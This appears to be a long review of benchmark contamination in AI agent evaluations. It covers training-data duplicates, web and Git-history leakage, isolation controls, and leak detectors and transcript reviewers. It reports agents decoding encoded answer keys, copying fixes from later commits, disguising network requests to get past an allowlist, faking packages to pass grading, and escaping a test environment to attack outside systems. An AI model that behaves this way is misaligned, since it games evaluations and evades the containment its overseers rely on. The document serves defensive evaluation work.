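A value closer to 1 means the texts are more alike. The search covered 1% of Olmo 3's main training data and all the data from its later training. A language model then judged candidates from the closest 0.1% of matches. It found duplicates for every item in MBPP and for 76% of the items in CodeForces, a collection of programming contest problems.

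These shares are less alarming than they sound. Flattening a list is a standard exercise, and people also learn to program by doing exercises. The MBPP result may reflect how elementary the problems are more than it reflects a leak. The CodeForces figure is also sensitive to the judge's mistakes, because a single false match is enough to mark an item. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs, about 63% of items would appear to have a duplicate after 100 candidates. However, Spiesberger and colleagues had a second model recheck the flagged pairs, which should have removed many false matches, and the first judge also missed some real matches.

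Comparing items that have close matches with items that don't will not settle the question either. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan in which models did better on the HumanEval and MBPP items most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. But Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates, so part of such a gap may arise because the matched items are easier.

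They therefore ran experiments that controlled what the model saw. They split a benchmark in half, trained Olmo 3 on copies or rewritten versions of one half, and tested it on the original items from both halves. They also tested it on a related benchmark to see whether it had learned something more general.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | After exact copies: seen half / unseen half | After near-duplicates: seen half / unseen half | Related benchmark, before and after near-duplicates |
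|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (mystery stories) | 66.0% | 87.9% / 87.3% | 87.5% / 87.9% | 28.3% → 29.8% |
| MBPP (Python exercises) | 46.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% | 55.1% / 53.6% | 55.3% → 67.0% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 39.2% / 36.2% | 50.1% → 49.3% |

The MuSR row is for the most heavily rewritten stories, and the ZebraLogic row is for paraphrased puzzles. Training on rewritten versions of half the MuSR stories raised accuracy by more than 20 points on both halves, including the half the model had never seen in any form. But the model did no better on a different set of detective puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning improvement on a benchmark that doesn't extend to related problems. It corresponds to what Angulo and colleagues call distributional contamination.

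The detective puzzles are a weak comparison, though. Olmo 3 initially scored only slightly above chance on them, so it may not have been good enough for any improvement to show. On MBPP, the gain did carry over to HumanEval, which looks more like ordinary learning. On ZebraLogic, near-duplicates hardly helped, and one heavily altered version lowered accuracy to about 28%. Olmo 3's original training data also contained exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, so many of the "unseen" puzzles were not new to it. Its developers have since corrected this error.

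Topic similarity does not explain the gains on MuSR. Training on non-duplicate examples that were close to the MuSR stories by the cosine measure left accuracy between 65% and 69%.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic amount of contamination. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches for MBPP were duplicates, which gives 0.4 × 0.001, or 4 duplicates per 10,000 training examples for each test item. They mixed rewritten MuSR stories into 10,000 ordinary training examples at that rate. Compared with training on clean data, this raised accuracy on unseen stories by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3 and 11.4 for Qwen3.5. Part of the gap for Olmo 3 arose because the model trained on clean data got worse. The rate comes from MBPP, and the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR, so the result shows what could happen to a benchmark whose problems are as common as simple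 programming exercises.

Singh and colleagues estimate inflation by subtracting the score on the clean items from the score on the whole benchmark. Gains on unseen items make this estimate too low, because they raise the score being subtracted. The model trained on exact copies of half the MuSR stories scores about 87.6% on the whole benchmark and 87.3% on the clean half. The estimated inflation would therefore be 0.3 points, although the training raised the score by more than 21 points.

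## Closing the routes before a run

Evaluators can choose items that the model is unlikely to have seen and control what the agent can access during the test, but they cannot remove test material from a trained model. Which items to choose and what access to allow depend on which sources the agent may properly use, and that depends on the ability the score is meant to measure.

### What the agent may use

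Material that gives away the answer in one test can be evidence the agent needs in another. *SWE-Time* (2026) tests whether agents understand how a software project changed over time. In one kind of task, the agent gets a report that something has stopped working and must find the commit that broke it, which would be impossible without the project's history. *SWE-Time* therefore keeps the history up to a cutoff chosen for each case and hides the developers' own finding about which commit was at fault.

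*VulnBump* (2026) asks agents to repair projects that rely on packages with known security holes. The usual remedy is to install a newer version of the package, so the package registries stay open. In a SWE-bench task, by contrast, a newer version of the project contains the answer. *VulnBump* does block GitHub and remove each project's history, because the project's own later fix could be in either place.

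A workable rule is to let the agent use any source a person could have consulted while the problem was still unsolved. This rule helps less with exam questions, where the evaluator has to decide whether the exam is testing knowledge or research. Han and colleagues recommend testing search agents on benchmarks made for information seeking, such as BrowseComp, rather than on general exams. To measure what a model can work out for itself, the evaluator can switch search off.

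### Filtering the live web

When the agent needs the web, the usual control is a blocklist. It can stop all three levels of leakage on the sites it covers, but only if the harness also removes those sites from the search results. If the harness only refuses to open them, the agent still sees the benchmark's name in the results, and perhaps a snippet with the answer.

A blocklist fails when other sites hold copies of the blocked material. Blocking Hugging Face lowered accuracy on the affected questions in Han and colleagues' tests, but research papers, blogs and other sites can hold the same questions. VulnBump had to block GitHub and three services that pass on its files, and it exempted two projects from the block because their set-up downloads files from GitHub. Blocking a large site also removes documentation and code that the agent could legitimately use.

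Blocking even an incomplete list of sites can change results substantially. Dan and colleagues describe a separate revision of SWE-Bench Pro that blocked code-hosting sites. With the leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. The 15 give a rough idea of how many results would change by chance.

Date filters hide pages published after a chosen day. Han and colleagues set Perplexity's filter to the day before each benchmark's release, which should exclude every later copy. But the filter relies on each page's recorded date, and Perplexity told them that pages without one may get through. A date filter also gives little protection to benchmarks made from older material. Exam questions may have been on study websites for years before someone collected them into a dataset, and the article a question is based on is always older than the question. Filtering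 by date also removes the agent's access to all later information, including corrections to earlier pages.

Benchmark designers can also make their files harder to read. Hugging Face lets a dataset's owner require users to request access, which is called gating. GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam are both gated, but anyone with access can upload an open copy. Such copies caused the leaks found by Han and colleagues, who asked for several of the copies to be removed or gated. Encoding the answers can also fail, as it did when Claude Opus 4.6 decoded BrowseComp's. Both measures can still help, since a login page or an unreadable file stopped some of that model's other attempts, but neither hides the benchmark's name.

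A canary string is a unique marker in the benchmark's files. It works only if model developers search their training data for the marker and discard the files that contain it. A harness could filter retrieved pages in the same way. Adding the marker takes almost no effort, but it is easily lost when the benchmark is copied. Han and colleagues found that uploaders had removed it from their copies of GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and a website that reprints a single question is unlikely to include it.

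Han and colleagues recommend using several filters together because each has different gaps. This reduces leaks, but the web keeps changing, so an evaluator can never be sure the filters caught everything.

### A fixed collection in place of the web

Evaluators can give the agent a search tool that covers only a stored set of documents, instead of filtering the web. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) did this for BrowseComp in *BrowseComp-Plus*. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and had it look for web pages that supported each clue. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the pages and looking for missing ones. This left 830 of the 1,266 questions.

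A collection of only supporting documents would make the search too easy. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, searched Google for those, and added the results as distractors. The final collection has 100,195 documents, with an average of 6.1 supporting documents per question.

In a later version of their paper, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) compare three conditions: no search, a keyword search tool, and a search tool that uses an embedding model to match by meaning.

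| Model | No search | Keyword search | Search by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4% | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% |

GPT-5 scored 59.9% with Google's live search, between its two scores on the fixed collection. This comparison cannot measure how much leaks contributed to the live score, because both the documents and the search method changed, and changing the search tool alone moved GPT-5's score by 14 points. The fixed collection also makes the test easier in one respect, because it is certain to contain the evidence for every question.

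A small collection might still misrepresent web search. To check this, the researchers added general web pages until the collection held about 9.8 million documents, almost a hundred times as many as before. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with search by meaning and rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with keyword search, so search by meaning remained the better tool. They tested only two weak agents, so the results provide little evidence of how more distractors would affect GPT-5.

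Other designers start from an existing collection. *DeepResearchGym* (2025) offers a free search service over two large stored samples of the web, and returns pages as they were when sampled. *DRBench Pro* (2026) uses a copy of English Wikipedia from July 2026. Wikipedia is unlikely to contain benchmark datasets or exam-preparation pages, whereas a general sample of the web keeps any leaked pages that were online at the time. Because a fixed collection gains no new pages, evaluators can search it once for the test questions and remove what they find.

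Many commercial research agents have built-in search that an outside evaluator cannot replace with a fixed collection. DRBench Pro therefore tests products such as o3 Deep Research on the live web and uses the Wikipedia copy only for models that it runs in its own research software. A fixed collection also doesn't prevent contamination through training. GPT-5 and o3 answered far more questions without search than the other models did. Chen, Ma and colleagues suggest this may mean that GPT-5 and o3 were trained on BrowseComp, though the two models may just know more.

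### Preparing a coding environment

Coding agents can find the fix in the project's history or on the web, so evaluators have to close both routes before a run. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), which describes the training of small coding agents, also audits 60 attempts by a larger model with both routes open. The model used a leak in 19 of its 39 successful attempts. It found the fix in the history in 17 attempts and downloaded the project's code in 7, and in some it did both.

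To remove the later history, Arctic-SWE detaches the working copy from its branch, deletes every branch and tag, and removes all links to online copies. It then clears Git's record of earlier positions and runs a clean-up that erases commits nothing points to any more. Any of these steps can fail without stopping the run, and in one case the clean-up was missing for 240 training steps before anyone noticed. Arctic-SWE now checks that no branches, tags or links remain. This check doesn't detect a failed clean-up, which leaves the commits on the disk, where Git commands can list them. Checking for the fix's commit directly would be safer.

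Deleting only the later commits may also be insufficient, because when a change brings back an old fault, an earlier commit may already contain the answer, as *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) points out. The paper replaces the whole history with a single commit of the faulty code, as Cursor's stricter harness did. This closes the route completely, but it removes the past changes that a programmer would normally consult. Gupta and colleagues kept those changes by removing only the later commits.

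Some evaluators leave the Git history in place and forbid the commands that display it. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bans `git log` and `git show`, and where an agent's settings cannot enforce the ban, it counts any successful run that used either command as a failure. The ban is incomplete because other Git commands can display old commits. Counting these runs as failures can also lower a score unfairly, because the agent may have used the command for an innocent purpose.

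Dan and colleagues restrict network access with an allowlist, which blocks all addresses except those listed. While the agent works, it can reach only the model that drives it. The harness also disables web tools that run outside the container, because restrictions on the container do not affect them. In one run, Gemini disguised a request for a software package as traffic to the permitted address, and the harness blocked it.

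Arctic-SWE stresses that the network itself must enforce the restriction. If the harness only configures the container to send its traffic through a filter, the agent can see and remove that setting. At the start of each run, Arctic-SWE's software tries to reach addresses that should be blocked and stops the run if any of them responds.

Closing the network can break tasks that need it. Evaluators can install most software packages in advance, but some tests contact live websites. Nine of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks failed in every offline attempt for this reason, whatever the agent submitted, and Arctic-SWE leaves them out of its scores. Dan and colleagues instead open the network during set-up and grading and close it only while the agent works. This keeps more tasks usable, though the agent's code runs during grading and could in principle contact the web then.

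Evaluators should also grade the result in a fresh copy of the environment, so that they can keep the hidden tests and labels out of the agent's reach until it has finished. A fresh copy also prevents some grader gaming. When agents could not download a package, a few built a fake one outside their submitted code. These runs passed in the agent's own container but failed in the fresh copy. A fake inside the submitted code would be copied over with it, so Dan and colleagues check for those separately.

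Isolation can fail. Angulo and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which models taking a security benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into other organisations' systems. The operator first said that the breach had reached an answer key, but an independent investigation concluded that the attack targeted the scoring program. The operator had deliberately relaxed the models' safety settings, and one incident can't show how often such escapes happen. Still, evaluators need to monitor the isolation boundary after setting it up, especially when testing hacking ability.

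### Keeping items out of training

A private test set keeps the questions and labels away from model developers and search engines, but it does not protect the documents used to write them. If a hospital writes confidential questions from published case reports, an agent with web access can look up the reports even if the model did not learn them in training. Angulo and colleagues consider such a benchmark contaminated from the moment it is created. They expect the problem to be common in law, medicine and security, where experts usually need a public record to establish the right answer.

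Designers can reduce this exposure by writing questions that draw on several documents, so that no single one contains the answer. They also have to keep the questions private during use. An agent that pastes a confidential question into a search engine has sent it to an outside company, and Han and colleagues warn that shared search logs can spread test items further. However, keeping the items private also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes, and public benchmarks have turned out to contain many.

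DeepSWE instead uses original tasks, which the company Datacurve had written from scratch. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes 113 tasks set in 91 active open-source projects and five programming languages. Datacurve never submitted the solutions to the projects, so no later release or commit should contain them. This protects against leaks both in training and during the test. Agents also work without internet access. The hand-written grading programs check how the software behaves instead of requiring a particular implementation, so a model gains less from remembering incidental details such as function names.

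Original tasks take a lot of work to write, and a small benchmark gives less precise scores. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, so the choice of tasks alone could give a score of 80% a margin of error of up to about 7 points either way. Models may also know its 91 projects well from training, even if they have never seen the tasks. Other researchers have already published altered versions of the tasks, so newer models may train on similar material.

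Renewing the test items regularly deals with this expiry. SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench, for example, keep collecting recent bugs from public projects. The fixes for these bugs are public too, so renewal protects only against training exposure, and evaluators still have to block the agent's access to the repository history and the network. They also need to know when the model's training data end, which usually only its developer can confirm. Renewal also makes comparisons over time harder. If a new model scores higher on October's items than an old one did on May's, October's items may be easier, and the evaluator has to run the old model on them to find out.

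### What isolation takes away

Disabling search in a benchmark designed to test it can remove most of what the benchmark measures. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-4.1 answered 3.9% of questions without search, 35.4% with the better search tool, and 93.5% when given all the supporting documents. Most of the difficulty is evidently in finding the documents, so a version without search would mostly test the model's recall. Letting agents search a fixed collection is a better compromise, although it leaves out the interactive pages, videos and changing content they meet on the real web.

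The loss is smaller in programming, where the agent still has the code and can run it. But programmers also read documentation and follow links in bug reports. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better* bans web access and acknowledges that its agents therefore cannot open the links or images in some reports, but it considers leaks the greater risk. Evaluators could restore some of the missing material by saving the relevant pages in the container, after checking that none of them contains the fix.

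If evaluators leave the web open to avoid this trade-off, telling the agent not to look for answers often helps. In the AgentPressureBench experiment, an explicit ban stopped almost every run from exploiting the labels. But Angulo and colleagues do not count instructions as a control, because the test's validity would then depend on whether the agent obeys. Less obedient models would also gain an advantage.

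An agent that obeys an instruction not to look up answers can still receive a leaked one in an ordinary search result. The instruction may also reveal that the task comes from a benchmark with answers online, which is close to a metadata leak. Dan and colleagues replaced a line telling agents not to edit the tests with a grading program that undoes such edits. Evaluators who can enforce a rule this way do not have to trust the agent to follow it.

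The table below rates each control only on the route it names. "Full" means the control stops that level of leakage if the evaluators set it up correctly, and "partial" means known ways around it remain.

| Control | Route | Metadata | Question context | Explicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Run-time, web | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Date filter | Run-time, web | Partial | Partial | Partial |
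| Gated or encoded dataset | Training and run-time | None | Partial | Partial |
| Canary string, if others filter on it | Training and run-time | None | Partial | Partial |
| Fixed collection without test items | Run-time, web | Full | Partial | Full |
| Network limited to the model | Run-time, web | Full | Full | Full |
| Later history removed | Run-time, project history | Partial | Partial | Partial |
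| History replaced by one commit | Run-time, project history | Full | Full | Full |
| Tests and labels kept in a separate grading environment | Run-time, files | None | Partial | Partial |
| Private test set | Training and run-time | None | Partial | Full while private |
| Newly written tasks | Training and run-time | None | Partial | Full until the solutions spread |
| Regularly renewed items | Training | None | Partial | Full until newer models train on them |
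| Instruction not to look | Run-time | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable |

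## Finding leaks in the record of a run

Isolation can fail, and some tests need the open web, so evaluators also have to look for leaks after a run. They can find only leaks that show up in the records the harness saved.

### What to save

A final answer and a score cannot show a leak. The harness should also save the following.

| What to save | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Search queries | Whether the agent was researching the subject or looking for the benchmark |
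| All returned addresses and snippets, including results the agent did not open | Benchmark names, and answers that appeared in a snippet |
| The text of every visited page | The question, its source or its answer |
| Commands and their output | Downloads, searches of a project's history, and files the agent read |
| Prompts and files that the harness supplied | Answers that the evaluators' own software gave away |
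| Provisional answers, with turn numbers | Whether the agent changed its answer after a leak |

Many research agents rely on a separate tool that opens a web page and passes on only an extract or a summary. The harness should save both the full page and the text the agent received, to show whether the page contained the answer and whether the answer reached the agent.

Error messages can also leak information. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests. Its error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark", and researchers noticed this only later.

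Full logs also let evaluators check for kinds of leaks discovered after the run. SWE-bench publishes logs for its leaderboard entries. CAISI notes that when users discovered that agents could find fixes in the projects' Git history, others went back through those logs to see how much this had affected the results.

Commercial research agents usually provide a much less complete record. Wang and colleagues tested three of them and had only the final answer, a summary and a list of visited web addresses to work from. They compared each question with the text of the listed pages and then checked by hand whether a matching page also contained the answer.

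This method can show that an agent visited a page containing the answer. It can't show whether the agent was looking for the benchmark or had already solved the question, because the agent's queries and provisional answers are missing. Search results that the agent saw but did not open are also missing, and a page may have changed between the agent's visit and the check. Wang and colleagues want vendors to release queries and intermediate evidence, and Han and colleagues suggest that vendors who will not publish full trajectories could at least publish abridged ones.

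### Metadata: matching addresses

The detector for benchmark metadata leakage needs only the search results.

1. List every address that each search returned, along with the query and the turn.
2. Compare each address with two lists of patterns. One contains sites that host datasets or exam questions, such as `huggingface.co/datasets` and `quizlet.com`. The other contains the benchmark's name, its variants and the addresses of known copies.
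3. Record any match as metadata leakage, and note which pattern matched.

Recording the matched patterns matters because some are much stronger evidence of a leak than others. Wang and colleagues' lists include "medmcqa", which is unlikely to appear in an unrelated web address, but also "quiz" and "question". For one benchmark, the list covers every page on Facebook. An evaluator who has kept the patterns can later exclude the weak matches without repeating the search.

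A matching Hugging Face address may lead only to a login page or to questions without labels, so a match does not show that answers leaked. Someone has to read what the agent received before assigning a higher level.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their lists miss some sites. They compared only their answer detector with human judgments, so the error rates of the other two detectors are unknown.

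### Question context: measuring overlap

To find copies of a question, Wang and colleagues look for the longest unbroken run of characters that the question and the retrieved text share. They divide its length by the length of the question:

overlap = length of longest common substring / length of question

Suppose a test contains this invented question, which is 68 characters long counting spaces and punctuation: "A 54-year-old man has chest pain after meals. What is the diagnosis?" The label is acid reflux. An agent finds four pages.

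| Text on the page | Longest shared run | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| The exact question | 68 characters | 1.00 |
| "A 61-year-old man has chest pain after meals. What is the diagnosis?" | 64 characters | 0.94 |
| "Acid reflux often causes chest pain after meals." | 25 characters | 0.37 |
| "After eating, a man of 54 feels pain in his chest. What is the cause?" | 14 characters | 0.21 |

The second page scores 0.94 even though it describes a different patient. The last page paraphrases the question but scores lower than the third, which is an ordinary medical statement. No cut-off can sort these four pages correctly, because any cut-off low enough to catch the paraphrase also flags the medical statement.

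Wang and colleagues do not state what cut-off they used. An evaluator can choose one by reading a sample of pages with different scores, and should set it before looking at how the leaks affected accuracy. It also helps to put both texts in lower case and standardise the spacing before comparing them, because a stray line break in a copied question would otherwise split the matching text in two.

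This detector will often miss the source a question was written from, because a question that paraphrases a fact from a research paper may share only a few words with the paper. Evaluators who know the sources of their questions can search the trajectories for the titles and web addresses of those sources.

Overlap cannot show whether the page also contains the answer, so Wang and colleagues run the answer detector as well and remove any page it marks as an explicit leak.

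### Explicit answers: a model as judge

For explicit answer leakage, Wang and colleagues use a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, as a judge.

1. Give the judge the question, the correct answer and the text that the agent retrieved.
2. Ask whether the text pairs long word-for-word passages of the question with the correct answer. The judge explains its reasoning and then returns true or false.
3. Have people read the pages that the judge marked as leaks, and a sample of those it did not mark.

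If the first page in the example adds "Answer: acid reflux", the judge should mark it as a leak. It should not mark the second page, because the patient is different. A search for the label alone would flag the third page, which contains the words "acid reflux", but that page is evidence an agent could legitimately use to work out the diagnosis.

The judge should also reject the paraphrased question, even if the correct answer appears right below it, because the instructions require matching text. Both text-based detectors therefore miss this leak. Evaluators could relax the rule to cover rewordings that keep every relevant detail the same, but this would probably produce more false alarms, so they would have to check the new version against human judgments.

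The judge also finds no leak when a study site shows its answer key as a scanned image, because the saved text doesn't contain the answers. That is the right result if the agent received only text. If the agent can read images, the harness has to save them and the judge has to be able to read them.

Coding tests allow a more direct check, because evaluators know the accepted fix and can search the commands and their output for it. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) reproduces a run on a Django bug in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 displayed a later commit and then submitted the same code, including the comments. The identical comments suggest copying, because programmers working independently would rarely write the same ones, even though they might well write the same short fix.

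### How accurate the answer detector is

A detector's precision is the share of the cases it flags that are real leaks, and its recall is the share of real leaks that it flags. Wang and colleagues checked the answer detector on two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What people checked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medbullets | The first 160 questions | 100% | 83.3% |
| MedQA | Only the cases that the judge had flagged | 94.85% | Not measured |

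The MedQA figure corresponds to about 37 of 39 flagged turns. The recall figure is much less certain. The judge flagged only 10 turns across all 298 Medbullets questions, so a recall of 83.3% means it must have found either 5 of 6 leaks or 10 of 12. With so few cases, the true recall could plausibly be as low as one half.

Missed leaks make a contamination rate a lower bound. An evaluator who knows both measures can estimate the real number:

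real leaks ≈ flagged cases × precision / recall

If a detector with the Medbullets figures flags 100 cases, there are about 100 × 1.00 / 0.833 = 120 real leaks. This estimate leaves out leaks that the human checkers also missed and leaks that never entered the saved record.

The rate is a lower bound only if the evaluator counts confirmed leaks. A detector that raises many false alarms can flag more cases than there are real leaks.

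### Reviewing whole transcripts

Detectors that look for particular addresses and texts miss routes that nobody thought of, so evaluators also have language models read the entire record of a run, which they often call a transcript. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes the system the centre used to search its old logs, which were too numerous to read by hand.

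Each reviewer model receives a transcript, the run's original score, the intended solution (such as the accepted fix for a bug) and a rubric. The rubric lists the known ways to cheat on the benchmark, with examples of what does and does not count, plus an "other" category for anything new. For each problem it finds, the reviewer returns a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. A separate flag marks cheating that led directly to a successful solution.

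Three different models review each transcript, and CAISI averages their scores and reports cases with an average of at least 5. Averaging reduces the effect of one reviewer's mistake, but it can hide a leak that only one reviewer noticed. A case with scores of 10, 2 and 2, for example, averages 4.7 and would go unreported. People then confirmed every successful case that NIST published.

CAISI developed the rubrics by starting with deliberately oversensitive reviewers that flagged, for example, any internet search or any successful solution that differed from the expected one. People then sorted the real cases from the false alarms and saved their decisions for testing later versions of the system. Transcripts on which the reviewers disagreed helped show where a rule was unclear.

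Giving reviewers the intended solution was especially useful for security challenges. Designers hide flags in many different places, so a reviewer that doesn't know where the flag should be can easily mistake a legitimate find for a leak. Clearer rules in the agents' instructions also reduced false alarms, presumably because the reviewers could see what the task allowed.

Dubois and colleagues, whose guide draws on the experience of CAISI, AISI and other evaluators, recommend making reviewer models quote the passage they flag, because the models can report things that are not in the transcript. Reviewer models also miss details in long transcripts, so evaluators can split these into shorter pieces. Evaluators also need to read some of the transcripts that no reviewer flagged to estimate recall. Successful runs with suspiciously few steps are a good place to look, because the agent may have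 found a shortcut.

### How often transcript reviewers are wrong

Mohl and colleagues tested this kind of review on five agent benchmarks, using GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as reviewers. One of their rubrics covered every way an answer could reach the agent, including web pages, leftover files and instructions that revealed too much. The reviewers checked 1,081 transcripts for such leaks. People then graded 333 of the transcripts, and the researchers weighted the results to represent the whole set.

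| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | Real leaks per 100 flagged transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39% | 70% | About 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62% | 42% | About 148 |

The last column applies the formula above. Reporting the unchecked flags would overstate the number of leaks with the first reviewer and understate it with the second. Counting every transcript that either model flagged raised recall only to 75%, with a precision of 37%.

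These reviewers did much worse than Wang and colleagues' judge, but their task was harder. The judge compared one text with a known question and answer, whereas the reviewers had to find any kind of leak in a long record, sometimes without knowing the answer. Mohl and colleagues also did not try to maximize the reviewers' performance. However, the human graders could see the reviewers' verdicts, which may have inflated the agreement between them. Dubois and colleagues recommend that graders not see such verdicts.

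Many of the false alarms arose because the reviewers misunderstood the test. They flagged nearly every transcript from CVE-Bench, in which agents attack vulnerable software, probably because looking for hidden information is part of the task. In one of Tau2-bench's conversations between a customer and a customer service agent, the customer asked which order contained a tablet, and GPT-5.4 mistook the order number in the reply for leaked information.

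Some leaks leave almost no trace in the transcript. While developing the reviewers, Mohl and colleagues altered tasks so that the agent always had access to the reference solution. The transcripts rarely showed this access clearly, and agents often did the work themselves and sometimes failed. A clean transcript is therefore weak evidence that the environment contained no answers, and evaluators have to inspect the environment separately.

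Mohl and colleagues also calculated how many clean transcripts it takes to rule out a given rate of leaks. If a share *p* of runs contains a leak and the reviewer's recall is *r*, the chance of finding none in *n* independent runs is

(1 − *p* × *r*)ⁿ

To rule out a leak rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, the chance of finding no leaks in the sample must be at most 0.05 when *p* is 0.05. A reviewer that finds every leak needs 59 transcripts with no leaks found, and one that finds half of all leaks needs 119. To rule out a rate of 1% or more, the second reviewer needs about 600. The calculation assumes that people have checked every flag and rejected the false alarms.

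### Comparing runs with one another

Reviewers that read one transcript at a time cannot notice that the same suspicious file appears in dozens of runs. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues) describes Meerkat, a system that searches many runs together. It groups similar transcripts into clusters and gives an agent the transcripts, the clusters and a plain-language description of the problem to look for. The agent decides which clusters to examine, compares runs within them, and scores each run by how likely it is to be part of a violation.

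Meerkat's advantage over single-run review depends on where the evidence is. Meerkat was far better at detecting misuse that someone had spread over several harmless-looking conversations. The improvement was small but consistent for detecting agents that gamed their tasks, where one transcript usually contains the evidence. Clustering also mattered, because an agent that searched the same transcripts without it often failed. A single-run reviewer may well be enough for an ordinary leak, such as one agent opening one answer page.

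Comparing runs is more useful when the leak comes from the harness. Stein and colleagues used Meerkat on 364 transcripts from ForgeCode, a coding agent that led the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard at the time, with a score of 81.8%. They found that ForgeCode's software had given the model instruction files named AGENTS.md, and that on two tasks these files clearly contained the graded answers. In one run, the agent copied the name of a language model from the file and then searched the same file to verify it.

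Stein and colleagues call this cheating by the developer. But the text in that run reads like notes on an earlier failed attempt, and the complete files are not public, so the transcripts are stronger evidence that a leak occurred than that anyone intended to cheat.

They also ran Meerkat on Cybench and confirmed by hand that agents had cheated in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%), which they describe as about four times more than earlier audits had found. This does not show that Meerkat would find four times as many cases in the same logs, because CAISI's 0.3% comes from different runs and is a share of all of them, not just the successful ones. Meerkat's 16 cases can also include forms of cheating that involve no leaked answer. A fair comparison would require running both methods on the same transcripts and having people check what each one found.

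## How much each level changed accuracy in web-search evaluations

A leak in a trajectory may not have changed the agent's answer. Researchers have estimated the effect by comparing an agent's accuracy on leaked questions with its accuracy on the rest of the benchmark, or by blocking the leak and asking the same questions again.

### Hugging Face copies and three Perplexity agents

Han and colleagues made the first such measurement in May and June 2025. They tested three Perplexity search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They chose Perplexity because its interface let them block sites, restrict searches to certain sites and filter pages by date. They tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI too, but these almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

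The table shows how often each agent retrieved an address that looked like a Hugging Face copy of the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Questions | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 3.36% | 3.44% | 3.36% |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 | 1.20% | 1.11% | 0.99% |
| GPQA | 448, each asked four times | 2.34% | 1.90% | 4.15% |

Han and colleagues summarise these results as about 3% of questions across the three benchmarks. That is close to the rate for Humanity's Last Exam, but the rate for all the runs together is about 2%.

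On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Pro scored over 10 points higher on the matched questions than on the others, and Sonar Deep Research scored 20 points higher. On SimpleQA, Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro answered every matched question correctly and scored about 7 points lower on the rest, but each had only about 50 matched questions, so the difference was not statistically significant. Sonar Deep Research scored only 1.3 points higher on the matched questions. On GPQA, the agents did no better on the matched questions, and sometimes slightly worse.

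Han and colleagues tested whether the matched questions were simply easier by blocking Hugging Face and asking the same questions again. Accuracy fell by about 15 points, so the copies probably did help. The effect on a whole benchmark is much smaller. If accuracy falls by 15 points on 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the total score falls by about half a point, which would matter only when comparing agents that are nearly tied.

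Blocking the site also lowered Sonar Deep Research's accuracy on the matched GPQA questions. These questions were probably harder than average for this agent, and the leaks offset some of that difficulty.

### Searching with parts of the web removed

Han and colleagues also ran the benchmarks under four restrictions. The table summarises the results for Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA.

| What the agent could search | Accuracy compared with unrestricted search |
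|---|---|
| Nothing | Much lower. Sonar Deep Research fell to about a third of its score on Humanity's Last Exam and to less than half on SimpleQA |
| Everything except Hugging Face | Slightly lower |
| Only Hugging Face | Well below the score with the date cutoff |
| Only pages dated before the benchmark's release | Lower, most clearly for Sonar Deep Research on Humanity's Last Exam, but well above the score without search |

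GPQA scores hardly changed under any of these conditions.

Agents scored low when they could search only Hugging Face, which suggests that they rarely found a usable copy of the test there. Han and colleagues conclude that most of the useful evidence, and potentially much of the contamination, is on other sites. The results support the claim about useful evidence better than the claim about contamination, because an agent that finds the answer in a relevant research paper has benefited from search without necessarily finding leaked test material.

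The lower scores under the date cutoff are also hard to interpret. Pages published after a benchmark's release include copies of it and papers that quote it, but also new research that an agent could legitimately use. Losing either kind of page could have lowered the scores.

Date filters can also let later information through. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's and DuckDuckGo's filters on forecasting questions whose answers became known only after the cutoff. The filtered results directly revealed the answer to 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Some pages had text added after their original date, and others linked to newer stories.

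These leaks greatly improved a model's forecasts. Its Brier score, the average squared error of its stated probabilities, was 0.10 with the leaky pages and 0.24 with clean ones, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. Perplexity's filter may work better, and results from forecasting news may not apply to exam questions. But if the filter has similar gaps, later pages still raised the date-cutoff scores somewhat.

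### How common each level was in medical benchmarks

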